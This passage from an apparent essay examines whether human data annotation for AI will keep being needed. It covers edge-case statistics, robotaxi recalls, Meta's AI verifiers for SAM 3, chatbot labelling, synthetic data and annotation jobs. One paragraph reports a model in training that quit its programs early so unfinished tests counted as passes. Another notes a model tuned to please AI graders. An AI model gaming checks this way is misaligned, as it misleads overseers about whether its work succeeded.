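This works because the next scene should be about as likely to be new as any one of the million would be to someone who had seen all the others. A scene would be new to that person only if it were the only one of its kind, which is true of 5,000 scenes in the million.

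With this much data, luck would rarely move the estimate by more than 0.02 percentage points. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that the method is reliable when there is a long tail of rare kinds, but can fail when frequencies drop off much faster.

A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. A person pushing a bicycle is not new if "person with a bicycle" is one kind, but may be if riding and pushing count separately. Finer divisions produce more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate. The method also requires the next scene to come from the same mixture as the earlier ones. A million scenes from a desert city are of little use for estimating how often a car will encounter something new in its first snowstorm.

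### How quickly new kinds thin out

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance, at one moment, that the next item is of an unseen kind. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) works out how that chance changes as data accumulates. It uses the simplest possible learner, which remembers every kind it has seen and fails only on new kinds, so its error rate equals the chance that the next item is of an unseen kind.

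Suppose the frequency of the k-th commonest kind falls as 1/k², so that the kind in 2,000th place turns up a quarter as often as the one in 1,000th place. The chance of something new then falls in three steps:

- After n items, the learner has probably seen the kinds that make up more than 1/n of all items.
- Since frequency falls as 1/k², those are the kinds down to a place on the list proportional to √n.
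- All the kinds beyond place k together make up a share proportional to 1/k, so the unseen share is proportional to 1/√n.

Cutting the chance of something new to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as much data. If the company with a million road scenes keeps going, it can expect roughly this:

| Scenes seen | Kinds seen | Chance that the next is new | Scenes per new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
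| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 0.005% | 20,000 |

New kinds of edge case never stop appearing, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of what the system encounters. Dzieza is right that wider use uncovers more of them, and the engineers are right that the rate slows, since a hundred times as much use uncovers only about ten times as many. A company that collects the same amount of data every year will find as many new kinds in the first year as in the next three combined. To keep finding them at a steady pace, it would have to collect three times as much data in the second year as in the first, and five times as much in the third.

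These figures depend heavily on the shape of the tail. By Hutter's general formula, if frequencies fell as 1/k³, cutting the chance of something new tenfold would take about 32 times as much data. If they fell as 1/k^1.25, it would take 100,000 times as much. If there were 1,000 kinds, all equally common, 10,000 items would bring that chance below 0.005 percent, and annotation would be temporary.

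Koopman (2018) makes a similar comparison for cars. Suppose a self-driving car has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each will come up about ten times during testing, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer, testing will reveal only about 1 percent of them. Fixing those would lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

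Nobody knows for sure which of these worlds is closer to real traffic. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his own slide. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a long-tailed formula fits the random variation in how both people and automated cars drive. That makes a long tail of road situations more plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they measured driving behaviour rather than counting kinds of scene.

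Hutter's calculation also assumes that the world stays the same. Dzieza told NPR's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans* that training data has to change as the world does. If 0.02 percent of what a smart refrigerator's camera captures is packaging that did not exist when the developer last collected data, no amount of older data can bring the chance of something new below 0.02 percent. Change therefore sets a minimum for the figures in the table's third column.

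A new use for AI is a bigger disruption because the labelling has to start again. A million labelled road scenes are little help to a robot that loads dishwashers. This makes Gray and Suri's version of the argument harder to refute than Dzieza's, but also harder to support. It depends on people continuing to think of new uses that require many new labels, and there are less than two decades of evidence that they do.

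### Models that generalise

Hutter's learner is much worse than a real model because it treats every kind as a separate fact, so having seen a red van would not help it with a blue one. A model that can learn the features vans share needs far fewer examples.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied how much this helps. They generated artificial data using something like a grammar, in which each label splits into symbols and those symbols split into further symbols, with several possible rules at every step. With 25 labels, 25 rules per symbol and three rounds of splitting in two, there are about 153 billion possible inputs. A learner that memorised them would need to see nearly all of them. A neural network can learn the rules instead, and if the rules are equally common, the paper's formula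 implies that it needs only about 390,000 examples.

They then made some rules much rarer than others. For networks that had to identify the label, the error eventually fell at the same slow rate that Hutter had calculated for memorising. Generalising saved an enormous amount of data because the networks no longer had to see every input, but they still had to see enough examples of every rule, including the rare ones.

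The rare rules did not, however, affect the long-run rate at which the error fell in networks that predicted the next symbol in a sequence, which is how large language models first learn from text. If the same is true of real language, the argument from edge cases is weaker for chatbots than for programs that classify what a car's cameras see. Real language and real streets are more complicated than this grammar, though, so the results may not carry over.

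Rare situations may also be harder to learn than Hutter's formula suggests. His learner needs to see each kind of situation only once, because each has a single right answer. But a driver can often change lanes, slow down or carry on, and a recording shows only one of these choices. According to Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, this ambiguity and the rarity of unusual situations together make learning slow. If frequencies fall as 1/k², Mobileye's formula implies that cutting error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times under Hutter's. Mobileye sells driving systems, so it has a commercial interest in how people think cars should learn.

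No annotator could have labelled in advance every scene that Waymo's taxis meet. The taxis can generalise to many new scenes, but they still fail in some. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It recalled all of them that month because some had driven into closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

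Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. That makes 11 known incidents in about six weeks, or one for every 400 cars.

Cones and police officers are common on the road. Dzieza labelled traffic cones when he tried annotation, and in 2023 Remotasks had people labelling traffic directors. School buses are also too common to count as edge cases, according to Tech Brew (2026), yet robotaxis have struggled with them. The recalls are therefore better evidence that failures continue than that new kinds of case keep appearing. Cones across a freeway lane may have been a new combination for Waymo's software, but the news reports do not describe its training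 data.

Image models have become much broader too. A program trained on ImageNet could only choose from a fixed list of categories. SAM 3, Meta's 2025 model, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines everything that matches. Some of that breadth comes from generalising, and some comes from training on many more concepts. SAM 3's training data covered about 4 million distinct concepts, while ImageNet had 5,247 categories in 2009.

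Better generalisation thus weakens the first premise but does not refute it. A model can handle many new combinations of things it knows, but it still has trouble when one of those things is rare, and sometimes even when none of them is rare.

### What a failure costs

The second premise is that these failures are expensive enough to fix. Some of the people Dzieza interviewed check a shop's recommendations by judging whether someone who bought one shirt would like another. Suppose the shop's software misjudges one rare kind of shirt 1,000 times a year, and each mistake loses the shop 5 cents in profit. The shop would lose $50 a year, which might be less than the cost of an engineer's first hour of work on the problem.

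Suppose a self-driving car's software has a fault that causes three crashes a year, at $500,000 each. Tubaro and colleagues put the price of labelling every pixel of an image at a few dollars, compared with a cent or two for assigning the image to a simple category. At $3 an image, 10,000 detailed labels would cost $30,000. If the labels fixed the fault, the developer would save $1.5 million a year, even though the car's failure is more than 300 times rarer than the shop's.

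The cost of a failure therefore determines how far down the tail failures are worth fixing. If every fix costs the same, a developer whose failures cost a million times as much can justify fixing kinds of failure that are a million times as rare. If frequencies fall as 1/k², those kinds are 1,000 times further down the list, so about 1,000 times as many kinds are worth fixing.

Carmakers seem to demand much more accuracy than other customers. Russell Ong of the labelling company iMerit told Tech Brew that many executives would be happy with 99.9 percent, but that traditional car companies had learned they needed something closer to 99.997 percent. That means 3 errors in 100,000 instead of 100. If errors fall as one over the square root of the amount of data, reaching 99.997 percent would take about 1,100 times as much data. Ong doesn't specify what the percentages measure, and iMerit profits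 when customers believe they need such high accuracy, but it isn't surprising that carmakers would want more accuracy than others.

A failure that costs little can still be worth fixing if it happens often enough. If the shop were large enough to misjudge that shirt 10 million times a year, it would lose $500,000. This helps explain why so much annotation deals with errors that would do little harm. Dzieza found that about as many people did routine upkeep as trained the newest chatbots. The upkeep included rating how sexually provocative online advertisements are. Most of the systems these people worked on served enormous numbers of users.

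A developer cares about its own costs, which may be much lower than the harm. A chatbot's bad legal advice can cost a user thousands of dollars and the developer nothing. Courts and regulators can raise the developer's costs. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that Waymo lost access to California's freeways shortly before the recalls. After a ban like that, closed lanes are expensive for the company whether or not anyone has been hurt.

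### Refuse, restrict or accept

Even an expensive failure does not always lead to new labels. Developers have several other options.

Developers can make the system refuse. A chatbot that reliably declines to give medical advice does not need to answer unusual medical questions correctly. Refusing works less well for a self-driving car, which cannot simply stop in the middle of a freeway. In either case, the software first has to detect a situation it can't handle.

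Companies can restrict where people use their systems. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo stopped driving on interstate highways across the United States two days before it announced the recalls. A taxi that stays off freeways will not enter a closed freeway lane, so nobody has to label data for that case. But the company gives up faster routes, which is a bigger drawback when more passengers want to use them.

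They can also accept the error. If a smart refrigerator misidentifies a redesigned milk carton as orange juice, its owner can look inside. The shop with the $50 problem would probably accept the error too, and most edge cases in low-stakes products may never reach an annotator.

Finally, they can pass the case to a person as it happens, as robotaxi companies do with their remote staff. Gray and Suri describe how Uber checked drivers' identities by comparing a new selfie with the photograph on file. If a driver had shaved off his beard and the software could not match the two photographs, an online worker, possibly in India, decided within moments whether he could pick up his passenger. This happened for about one in 100 American pickups, or 13,000 times a day.

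If Koopman is right that there are too many edge cases to train for, that is partly an argument against annotation. The rarer a kind of case is, the less a developer gains by collecting and labelling examples of it, and the more sense it makes to have someone on call, a job that may last but isn't annotation.

When a developer fixes a model, outsiders can rarely tell whether annotators were involved. Waymo is addressing its November recalls with a software update. Its engineers may have paid people to label thousands more cones and hand signals, had another model label them, or rewritten a rule about when a car may change lanes.

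## Can machines label the hard cases?

Self-driving companies rarely reveal who labels their difficult scenes, but Meta has published a detailed account of how it divided labelling between people and models. Its November 2025 model, SAM 3, outlines whatever a short phrase describes. To train it, Meta needed millions of pictures paired with phrases, with every matching object outlined. People checked every outline at first, but Meta eventually produced a dataset that no person had checked.

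### How Meta trained models to check labels

Carion and colleagues describe a labeling process whose steps stayed the same throughout. One model proposed a phrase for a picture, and another outlined whatever seemed to match it. A checker accepted or rejected each outline. Another checker then looked at the accepted outlines and decided whether any matching object was missing. If so, an annotator added it with a few clicks.

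In phase 1, people did all the checking. They checked 4.3 million pairs, each a picture and a phrase, and Meta trained the first version of SAM 3 on the results.

Meta then used the same decisions to train AI verifiers, which were versions of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that can also process pictures. A verifier received a picture with an outline drawn on it, a shortened version of the annotators' guidelines and a multiple-choice question, and was trained to choose the answer a person had given. The verifiers did much of the checking in phase 2, which added 122 million pairs, while people concentrated on correcting the pictures that failed the check.

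| Stage | Amount of data | Who checked the outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs | People |
| Phase 2 | 122 million pairs | People and AI verifiers |
| Phase 3 | 19.5 million pairs, from more kinds of picture | Mainly AI verifiers |
| Phase 4 | 134,000 video-phrase pairs | People |
| Synthetic set | 1.7 billion picture-phrase pairs | AI verifiers only |

Software also searched for cases that SAM 3 got wrong. For a picture of a grey Siamese cat, it might propose "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua" and keep the phrase only if SAM 3 wrongly outlined the Siamese. In the main dataset, which covers the first three phases, 88.5 percent of the phrases match nothing in their picture. So some of the work of finding a model's failures no longer needs people either.

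Meta compared the verifiers with people on items that several people had checked, setting one person's answer aside and treating the majority of the other answers as correct. The verifiers matched the majority on 77.7 percent of decisions about single outlines, compared with 75 percent for individual people. On whether any object was missing, the verifiers matched it 81.1 percent of the time and people 81.8 percent.

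The verifiers probably did well because they had learned from many people's decisions. One annotator may be unusually strict about ragged edges, but a model trained on a large group learns the group's usual standard, and a majority vote reflects the same standard. The test therefore shows that the verifiers predict most annotators' decisions well, but not whether they would detect a mistake that most annotators make.

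### What was left for people

Meta timed its annotators on pictures of food and drink, using versions of SAM 3 and the verifiers that had not been trained on that subject. Many of the phrases were obscure, such as "kefir" and "pastille", so annotators sometimes had to look them up. The table shows how many seconds of human work each picture-phrase pair took.

| | People outline everything | People check and correct a model's outlines | AI verifiers check, people correct |
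|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matches something | 236 | 207 | 152 |
| Phrase matches nothing | 71 | 30 | 6 |
| Average for Meta's mix | 90 | 50 | 23 |

The verifiers cut the average time per pair from 50 seconds to 23, mostly by confirming that there was nothing to outline. They helped much less when the picture contained the object, because a person still had to correct the outlines, which took about two and a half minutes per pair. These pairs took up just under half of people's time before Meta introduced the verifiers and about three-quarters afterwards.

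Saving time on each pair did not necessarily reduce total human work. Phase 2 covered 28 times as many pairs as phase 1, so the total would have fallen only if the time per pair had dropped by more than 96 percent. In the food test, it dropped by 54 percent. The saving in phase 2 may have been larger, since the models kept improving.

People also had to supply new labels when Meta moved to unfamiliar kinds of images. The verifiers that judged single outlines usually did as well as people immediately. The ones that checked for missing objects did worse at first, but caught up after training on a few thousand labels from the new field, compared with the roughly 10 million human labels Meta had used in the last stage of training its verifiers.

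SAM 3 has similar gaps. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) notes that the model has trouble with specialist terms such as "platelet", especially in medical and scientific images. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on 100 specialised datasets, where it scored an average of 15.2 out of 100 without extra training. After training on ten labelled examples per category, it scored 36.5. Edge cases may therefore still need a person with specialist knowledge to label examples, but perhaps only for a few hours.

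Video was harder to automate. People checked every label in Meta's video set, and software directed them to crowded clips where SAM 3 was likely to lose track of an object.

On its main benchmark, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored an estimated 72.8, so the model reached 74 percent of human performance. The score combines how reliably the model recognises whether the object is present with how well its outlines fit. When Meta used the AI verifiers to remove SAM 3's mistakes, the score rose to 62.3, or 86 percent of the human figure. Checking an outline is easier than drawing one, so a model can catch some of another model's errors without new human labels.

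The human score also depends on which annotators are compared. Meta had three people label each picture and compared the two who agreed best. On the part of the benchmark where all three sets of labels were available, these best-matching pairs scored 76.2, while two annotators picked at random scored only 55.5 against each other. Much of the apparent error on this benchmark is therefore disagreement about what the phrase means.

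Meta also let its annotators reject phrases that were too vague to outline, such as "it" or "blue", and items they were still unsure about after looking them up. This made the labels more consistent but removed some of the hardest cases before the verifiers could learn from them.

### Chatbots compared with paid annotators

In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and the position they took. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and its labels cost less than a third of a cent each, about a thirtieth of what the workers' labels cost.

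The researchers measured accuracy against the labels of two trained annotators, counting only the texts on which the two agreed. This sensibly avoids marking people against doubtful answers, but it excludes the texts that a careful reader could label either way, so the result provides little evidence about the hard cases. The people in the comparison were also anonymous crowdworkers, while the trained annotators' labels served as the standard.

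*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict how much people would disagree about a text. The models did this poorly, even though they can be good at predicting the majority's answer. Models trained to reason step by step, which usually helps, were worse at predicting disagreement, perhaps because this training rewards a model for settling on a single answer.

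A model that confidently labels a striped shirt "red" may be enough for a developer who wants only the majority's label. But that label doesn't show that 60 percent of people would call the shirt red, so a developer who wants to know the percentage still has to ask people.

A common compromise is to let a model label the items it is confident about and send the rest to people. Suppose a model confidently labels 8,000 of 10,000 comments and gets 97 percent of those right. People then label only the other 2,000, but the model has made 240 mistakes that nobody checks. Models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, so some of those mistakes are likely to be edge cases.

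The developer can have people check a random sample of the confident labels. In a sample of 400, they would find about 12 mistakes, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. But a sample that small would probably miss a kind of comment that makes up one in 1,000, even if the model always mislabels it.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Some supposedly human labels come from chatbots anyway. The Kenyan annotator who had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers was one of many. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a program trained to recognise machine-written text. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and the share was probably lower for tasks such as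 drawing boxes, because chatbots are especially good at summarising. But chatbots have become much better since then.

Vendors forbid annotators from using AI to do their tasks and dismiss people for it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors who work on OpenAI's models through training companies, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the two said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Nobody has published a count. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

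One dismissed contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had not enjoyed the job and said, "I just needed a little boost".

Annotators who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. An internal document tells the contractors who review others' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. The reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate a comment. They look instead for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell the people they suspect which clues they relied on. A fluent writer who works quickly could easily come under suspicion, and the secrecy would make the accusation hard to contest.

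Meta builds AI verifiers while Mercor dismisses people for using AI, but the two cases differ. Meta knew which labels came from a model and had measured how often that model agreed with people. A developer that receives chatbot answers under a person's name doesn't know how far to trust them, and pays a person's wage for answers it could have generated itself for a fraction of a cent.

Secret chatbot use also defeats majority voting, which works only if annotators make mistakes independently. If three annotators paste the question into the same chatbot and get the same answer, the vote is only as accurate as the chatbot. Because the annotators would agree perfectly, their labels would look better than those from people who did the work themselves.

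Human labels can be poor even when annotators don't use a chatbot. Another contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Boredom and resentment weaken the case for human labels, because developers pay extra for human judgement that they sometimes don't receive.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

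Developers have several ways to train a chatbot with fewer human labels. One is to have a model do the rating. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described an early version at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, and it works in two stages:

1. The chatbot answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the chatbot on the rewritten answers.
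2. The chatbot produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the one that fits the principles better. These choices take the place of human ratings in training the reward model.

People wrote the principles, but nobody had to label individual answers as harmful. A short list of principles could replace tens of thousands of ratings and spare annotators from reading a lot of unpleasant material. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness.

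Like human rating, the method has the weakness that training reinforces whatever the rater rewards. Bai and colleagues found that a chatbot trained too long in this way became preachy, telling people that they were valid, valued and cared for in response to most of the hostile prompts. A person would tire of reading this reassurance repeatedly, but it breaks no principle, so a model that checks answers one at a time is unlikely to mark it down.

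Newer models may have a similar problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is his impression, based partly on other users' reactions, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model. But it is what one would expect if AI graders supplied much of the reward and shared a blind spot.

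Written principles also don't settle the difficult cases. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" conflict when someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A model can apply the principles consistently to a million such questions, but if it balances them wrongly, every answer will have the same mistake. A developer can discover the mistake only by having someone read a sample of the answers.

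### Rewards from automatic checks

Nobody has to rate an answer that a computer can test, such as code or the answer to a maths problem with a known solution.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without worked solutions written by people (*DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The model's accuracy on a difficult American maths competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent.

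The resulting model was good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read because it switched between languages. The reward had depended on the answer and its format, so training did little to make the reasoning readable. For the version it released, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of clear reasoning, some of which human annotators had tidied up. People were still needed for readability, which the automatic check couldn't measure, but they had to produce only a small amount of data.

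Automatic checks can also reward cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that an OpenAI model in training discovered a flaw in its programming exercises. A program could quit before all the tests had run, and the software would still count it as a success. Training then reinforced this trick along with the genuine solutions, until the developers noticed. The tests measured whether the software reported a failure, which usually matches whether the program works, but a model can learn to exploit the cases where the two differ.

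Automatic checks can replace labels only for failures that someone has anticipated. This is their main limitation for edge cases, many of which nobody has anticipated. A programmer who forgets that some years have 366 days probably won't write code or a test for 29 February. The model can then pass every test and still fail on that date.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a computer produces, such as an artificial street scene or a picture that a model has labelled without human help. Meta's 1.7 billion extra pairs are of the second kind, since the pictures were real but no one checked the labels.

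They helped SAM 3, but less than the smaller dataset that people had worked on. Carion and colleagues trained versions of the model on different combinations of data, in shorter runs than the final one:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 23.7 |
| Public and synthetic data | 32.8 |
| Public data and Meta's main dataset | 45.5 |
| All three | 47.4 |

The synthetic dataset had more than ten times as many pairs as the main one, but it raised the score by only 9 points, compared with 22 for the main dataset. Using both raised the score by only 2 points more than the main dataset alone. Many labels in the main dataset had been checked only by an AI verifier, so this isn't a pure comparison of people and machines. But people had corrected the labels on pictures that SAM 3 got wrong, which is the most likely reason for the difference.

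Another experiment is more favourable to synthetic data. Meta removed all food and drink pictures from the training data of SAM 3 and its verifiers. It then compared three ways to teach the model about food: labels that people had corrected, labels that only the verifiers had checked, and SAM 3's unchecked guesses. The unchecked guesses helped a little. The verified labels, which needed no human work on the new subject, were slightly worse than the corrected ones at first but caught up as the amount of data grew.

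This is the best evidence in Meta's paper against the third premise, because a model learned an unfamiliar subject without new labels from people. It worked only when Meta mixed the synthetic labels with an equal amount of its main dataset, which contained much earlier human work. Without that data, the model trained on synthetic labels stayed further behind, mainly because those labels missed more objects. Llama's training data also presumably included a lot about food. For a subject entirely absent from both models' training data, the verifiers would have had no basis for judging the labels.

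Synthetic data is riskier when each model learns mostly from the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models trained this way gradually lose the tails of the original data, which means the rare cases disappear first.

Rare cases can disappear when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose one in every 1,000 pictures shows a car towing a boat. A model learns this frequency perfectly and generates 1,000 new pictures to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them shows a car towing a boat. In that case, the successor never learns about such scenes, and the next model can't learn about them from the successor. A kind of scene that makes up one picture in ten would almost never disappear this way.

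Developers can avoid the worst of this problem by keeping the original data in the mixture, as Meta did. They can also generate rare scenes with a simulator, which can produce thousands of cars towing boats at dusk, in rain or on a bend. It labels every pixel correctly because it placed each object in the scene. But someone first has to know that cars towing boats are a problem, and the simulated boats must look and move enough like real ones for a model trained on them to recognize real ones.

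### Judging work that has no answer key

Many of the best-paid annotators now judge work that has no automatic check, such as legal memos and business plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is one of the few careful tests of whether models can judge such work. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers in the field scored each one from 1 to 5.

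After the researchers read the proposals on their own, their estimated agreement was just 53 percent. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about, and to 77 percent when the test included only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

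The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 percent, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

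The 77 percent figure is an estimate that assumes a different person scores each proposal. Agreement was 83 percent when the same researcher had scored both, but only 50 pairs were scored that way. The test includes only pairs on which experts were confident and saw a clear difference, so closer calls would presumably be harder for both models and people.

The test may make models look worse than they are. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models may have paid too much attention to how directly each one answered it. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and no web searches. The researchers agreed more after they talked to each other, but the models had no equivalent chance to reconsider.

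Models can do research of this kind well when a benchmark scores their attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported, also in August 2026, that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception and excessive flattery. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could try a method, look at the score and try again, whereas a model in TASTE had to predict which idea was worth trying before anyone had tried it.

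Models may also be biased towards their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a developer used such a model to grade reports, training would favour reports like the model's own, and the grader would keep giving them high marks. A person would have to compare the reports with good human work to discover the problem.

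The tasks all came from a single organisation, whose own staff graded them. Models might show less bias in other fields. A detailed rubric would probably also reduce the bias, because a checklist leaves less room for a general preference, but an expert would have to write it.

### Facts and decisions

Some labels record facts that don't depend on who is asking, such as whether a photograph contains a school bus. A model that recognises buses better than people do can take over that label completely. Software can sometimes label a difficult image by using an easier one. For example, a car's camera may record a distant shape that neither a person nor a model could identify from those frames alone, but three seconds later the shape may be clearly a man carrying a ladder. A program can then track the shape back through the recording and label the earlier frames correctly.

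A model can't supply a fact that its data does not contain. If a dairy redesigns its milk carton and leaves the word "milk" off the front, both a model and an annotator may be unable to tell what is inside from a photograph of the front. The developer needs information from another source, perhaps the dairy's product list, and getting it may not require an annotator.

Other labels record a decision about what the developer wants. One example, from Carion and colleagues, is whether an outline of a mirror should include the frame. Measuring the mirror more precisely won't settle this, because someone selling replacement glass wants the frame left out and someone furnishing a room wants it included.

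Training SAM 3 on labels split between the two readings would leave it without a clear answer, as with the reflected blouses. Meta therefore trained it to give two answers to each phrase, and trained another part of the model to predict which was more likely to be right. This reduced overlapping outlines by 15 percent. But the prediction can only reflect how annotators usually read the phrase, so the glass seller may still get an outline that includes the frame.

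A model can often guess how a client would want a new case labeled from the client's earlier decisions. If the clothing client from Dzieza's training course wants labels on blouses reflected in mirrors, it probably wants them on blouses reflected in shop windows too. The guess becomes less reliable as new cases become less like the old ones, and those are the cases that most need a decision. The client may never have considered how to label the people who direct traffic and then eat lunch on the pavement. If so, a model has no right answer to predict until somebody chooses one.

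Someone with authority has to make such decisions, usually an engineer or a client rather than an annotator. Annotators have noticed the problem and then applied the answer to thousands of pictures. An AI verifier can now do most of that labeling. It can also flag pictures for which its confidence is low, but it will miss those it labels wrongly with high confidence.

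## How much work is left, and for whom

New kinds of case could keep arriving forever and still employ hardly anyone. The fourth premise is about the amount of work, which depends on three things:

human hours = items that need labels × share sent to people × time per item

Suppose a company has a million items to label every day. It sends 10 percent to people, and a model labels the rest. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 items take 3 million seconds, or about 833 hours. That is an eight-hour day's work for about 104 people. The table shows what happens when the model improves and the company sends only 1 percent to people.

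| Items a day | Share sent to people | Seconds per item | Hours a day | People, at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 30 | 833 | 104 |
| 1 million | 1% | 30 | 83 | 10 |
| 2 million | 1% | 30 | 167 | 21 |
| 10 million | 1% | 30 | 833 | 104 |
| 2 million | 1% | 150 | 833 | 104 |

The number of items has to rise tenfold to keep all 104 people busy. If it only doubles, about 167 hours of work remain. In the last row, the jobs are kept because the remaining items take longer. Remaining items often do, since models handle the easy ones first, but with only twice as many items, each would have to take five times as long.

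The outlook for work on edge cases is worse than one would expect from the number of new kinds. Under Hutter's assumptions, a company that collects the same amount of data every year might find 10,000 kinds of scene in the first year and about 2,700 new ones in the fourth. If each kind needs 1,000 labels at 30 seconds each, labeling the first year's kinds would take 42 full-time workers, and labeling the fourth year's would take only 11. Nearly three-quarters of the jobs would be gone by then, even though the first premise would still be true.

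The number of items could grow fast enough to make up for this. Dzieza compares AI to the typewriter, which ended the drudgery of handwriting but led to so much new paperwork that offices hired typists to deal with it. The comparison works for the first few decades, but most typists' jobs later disappeared when their bosses got computers.

### Wang and Altman, three years on

In 2023, Wang predicted that spending on human data would soon match spending on computing, and Altman predicted that the need for data would fall. Wang's prediction has clearly been wrong so far, but that doesn't make Altman's right, because the two are about different quantities.

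Spending on data has grown. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* reports that Scale AI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $750 million in late 2023, about three times its earlier level. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates $1.5 billion for the end of 2024. AI researcher Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* estimates that data vendors now receive a total of roughly $7 billion a year, not counting what AI companies spend on their own data projects.

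Computing costs far more than annotation. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions' On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble*). Even $1 trillion over ten years would be $100 billion a year, 14 times DePue's figure of $7 billion for all the vendors together. Data centres are also used to answer users' questions, so only some of that money would go on training, but a tenth of it would still be more than DePue's figure.

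DePue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. He argues that computing and data deserve similar budgets because models improve when developers increase both together. That doesn't follow, because the two can be equally necessary without costing the same.

Altman's prediction is harder to judge, because spending can rise while the amount of human work falls. In 2023, a basic preference rating sold for about $1 and an expert's rating for $50 or more, according to Dzieza. If a developer quadrupled its budget while the average hourly rate rose from $15 to $90, it would buy a third fewer hours of work.

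DePue's estimate gives a rough idea of how much work there is now. Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what it bills clients, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. If two-thirds of the $7 billion reaches annotators and they average $50 an hour, it pays for 93 million hours of work, or about 47,000 full-time jobs. At $5 an hour, it would pay for about 470,000 jobs. The true number depends mostly on how much of the money goes to experts, which nobody has published.

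### Who cut jobs, and why

A vendor may dismiss annotators because it lost a client to a rival, in which case someone else is now doing the work. This mostly explains the dismissals at Scale AI.

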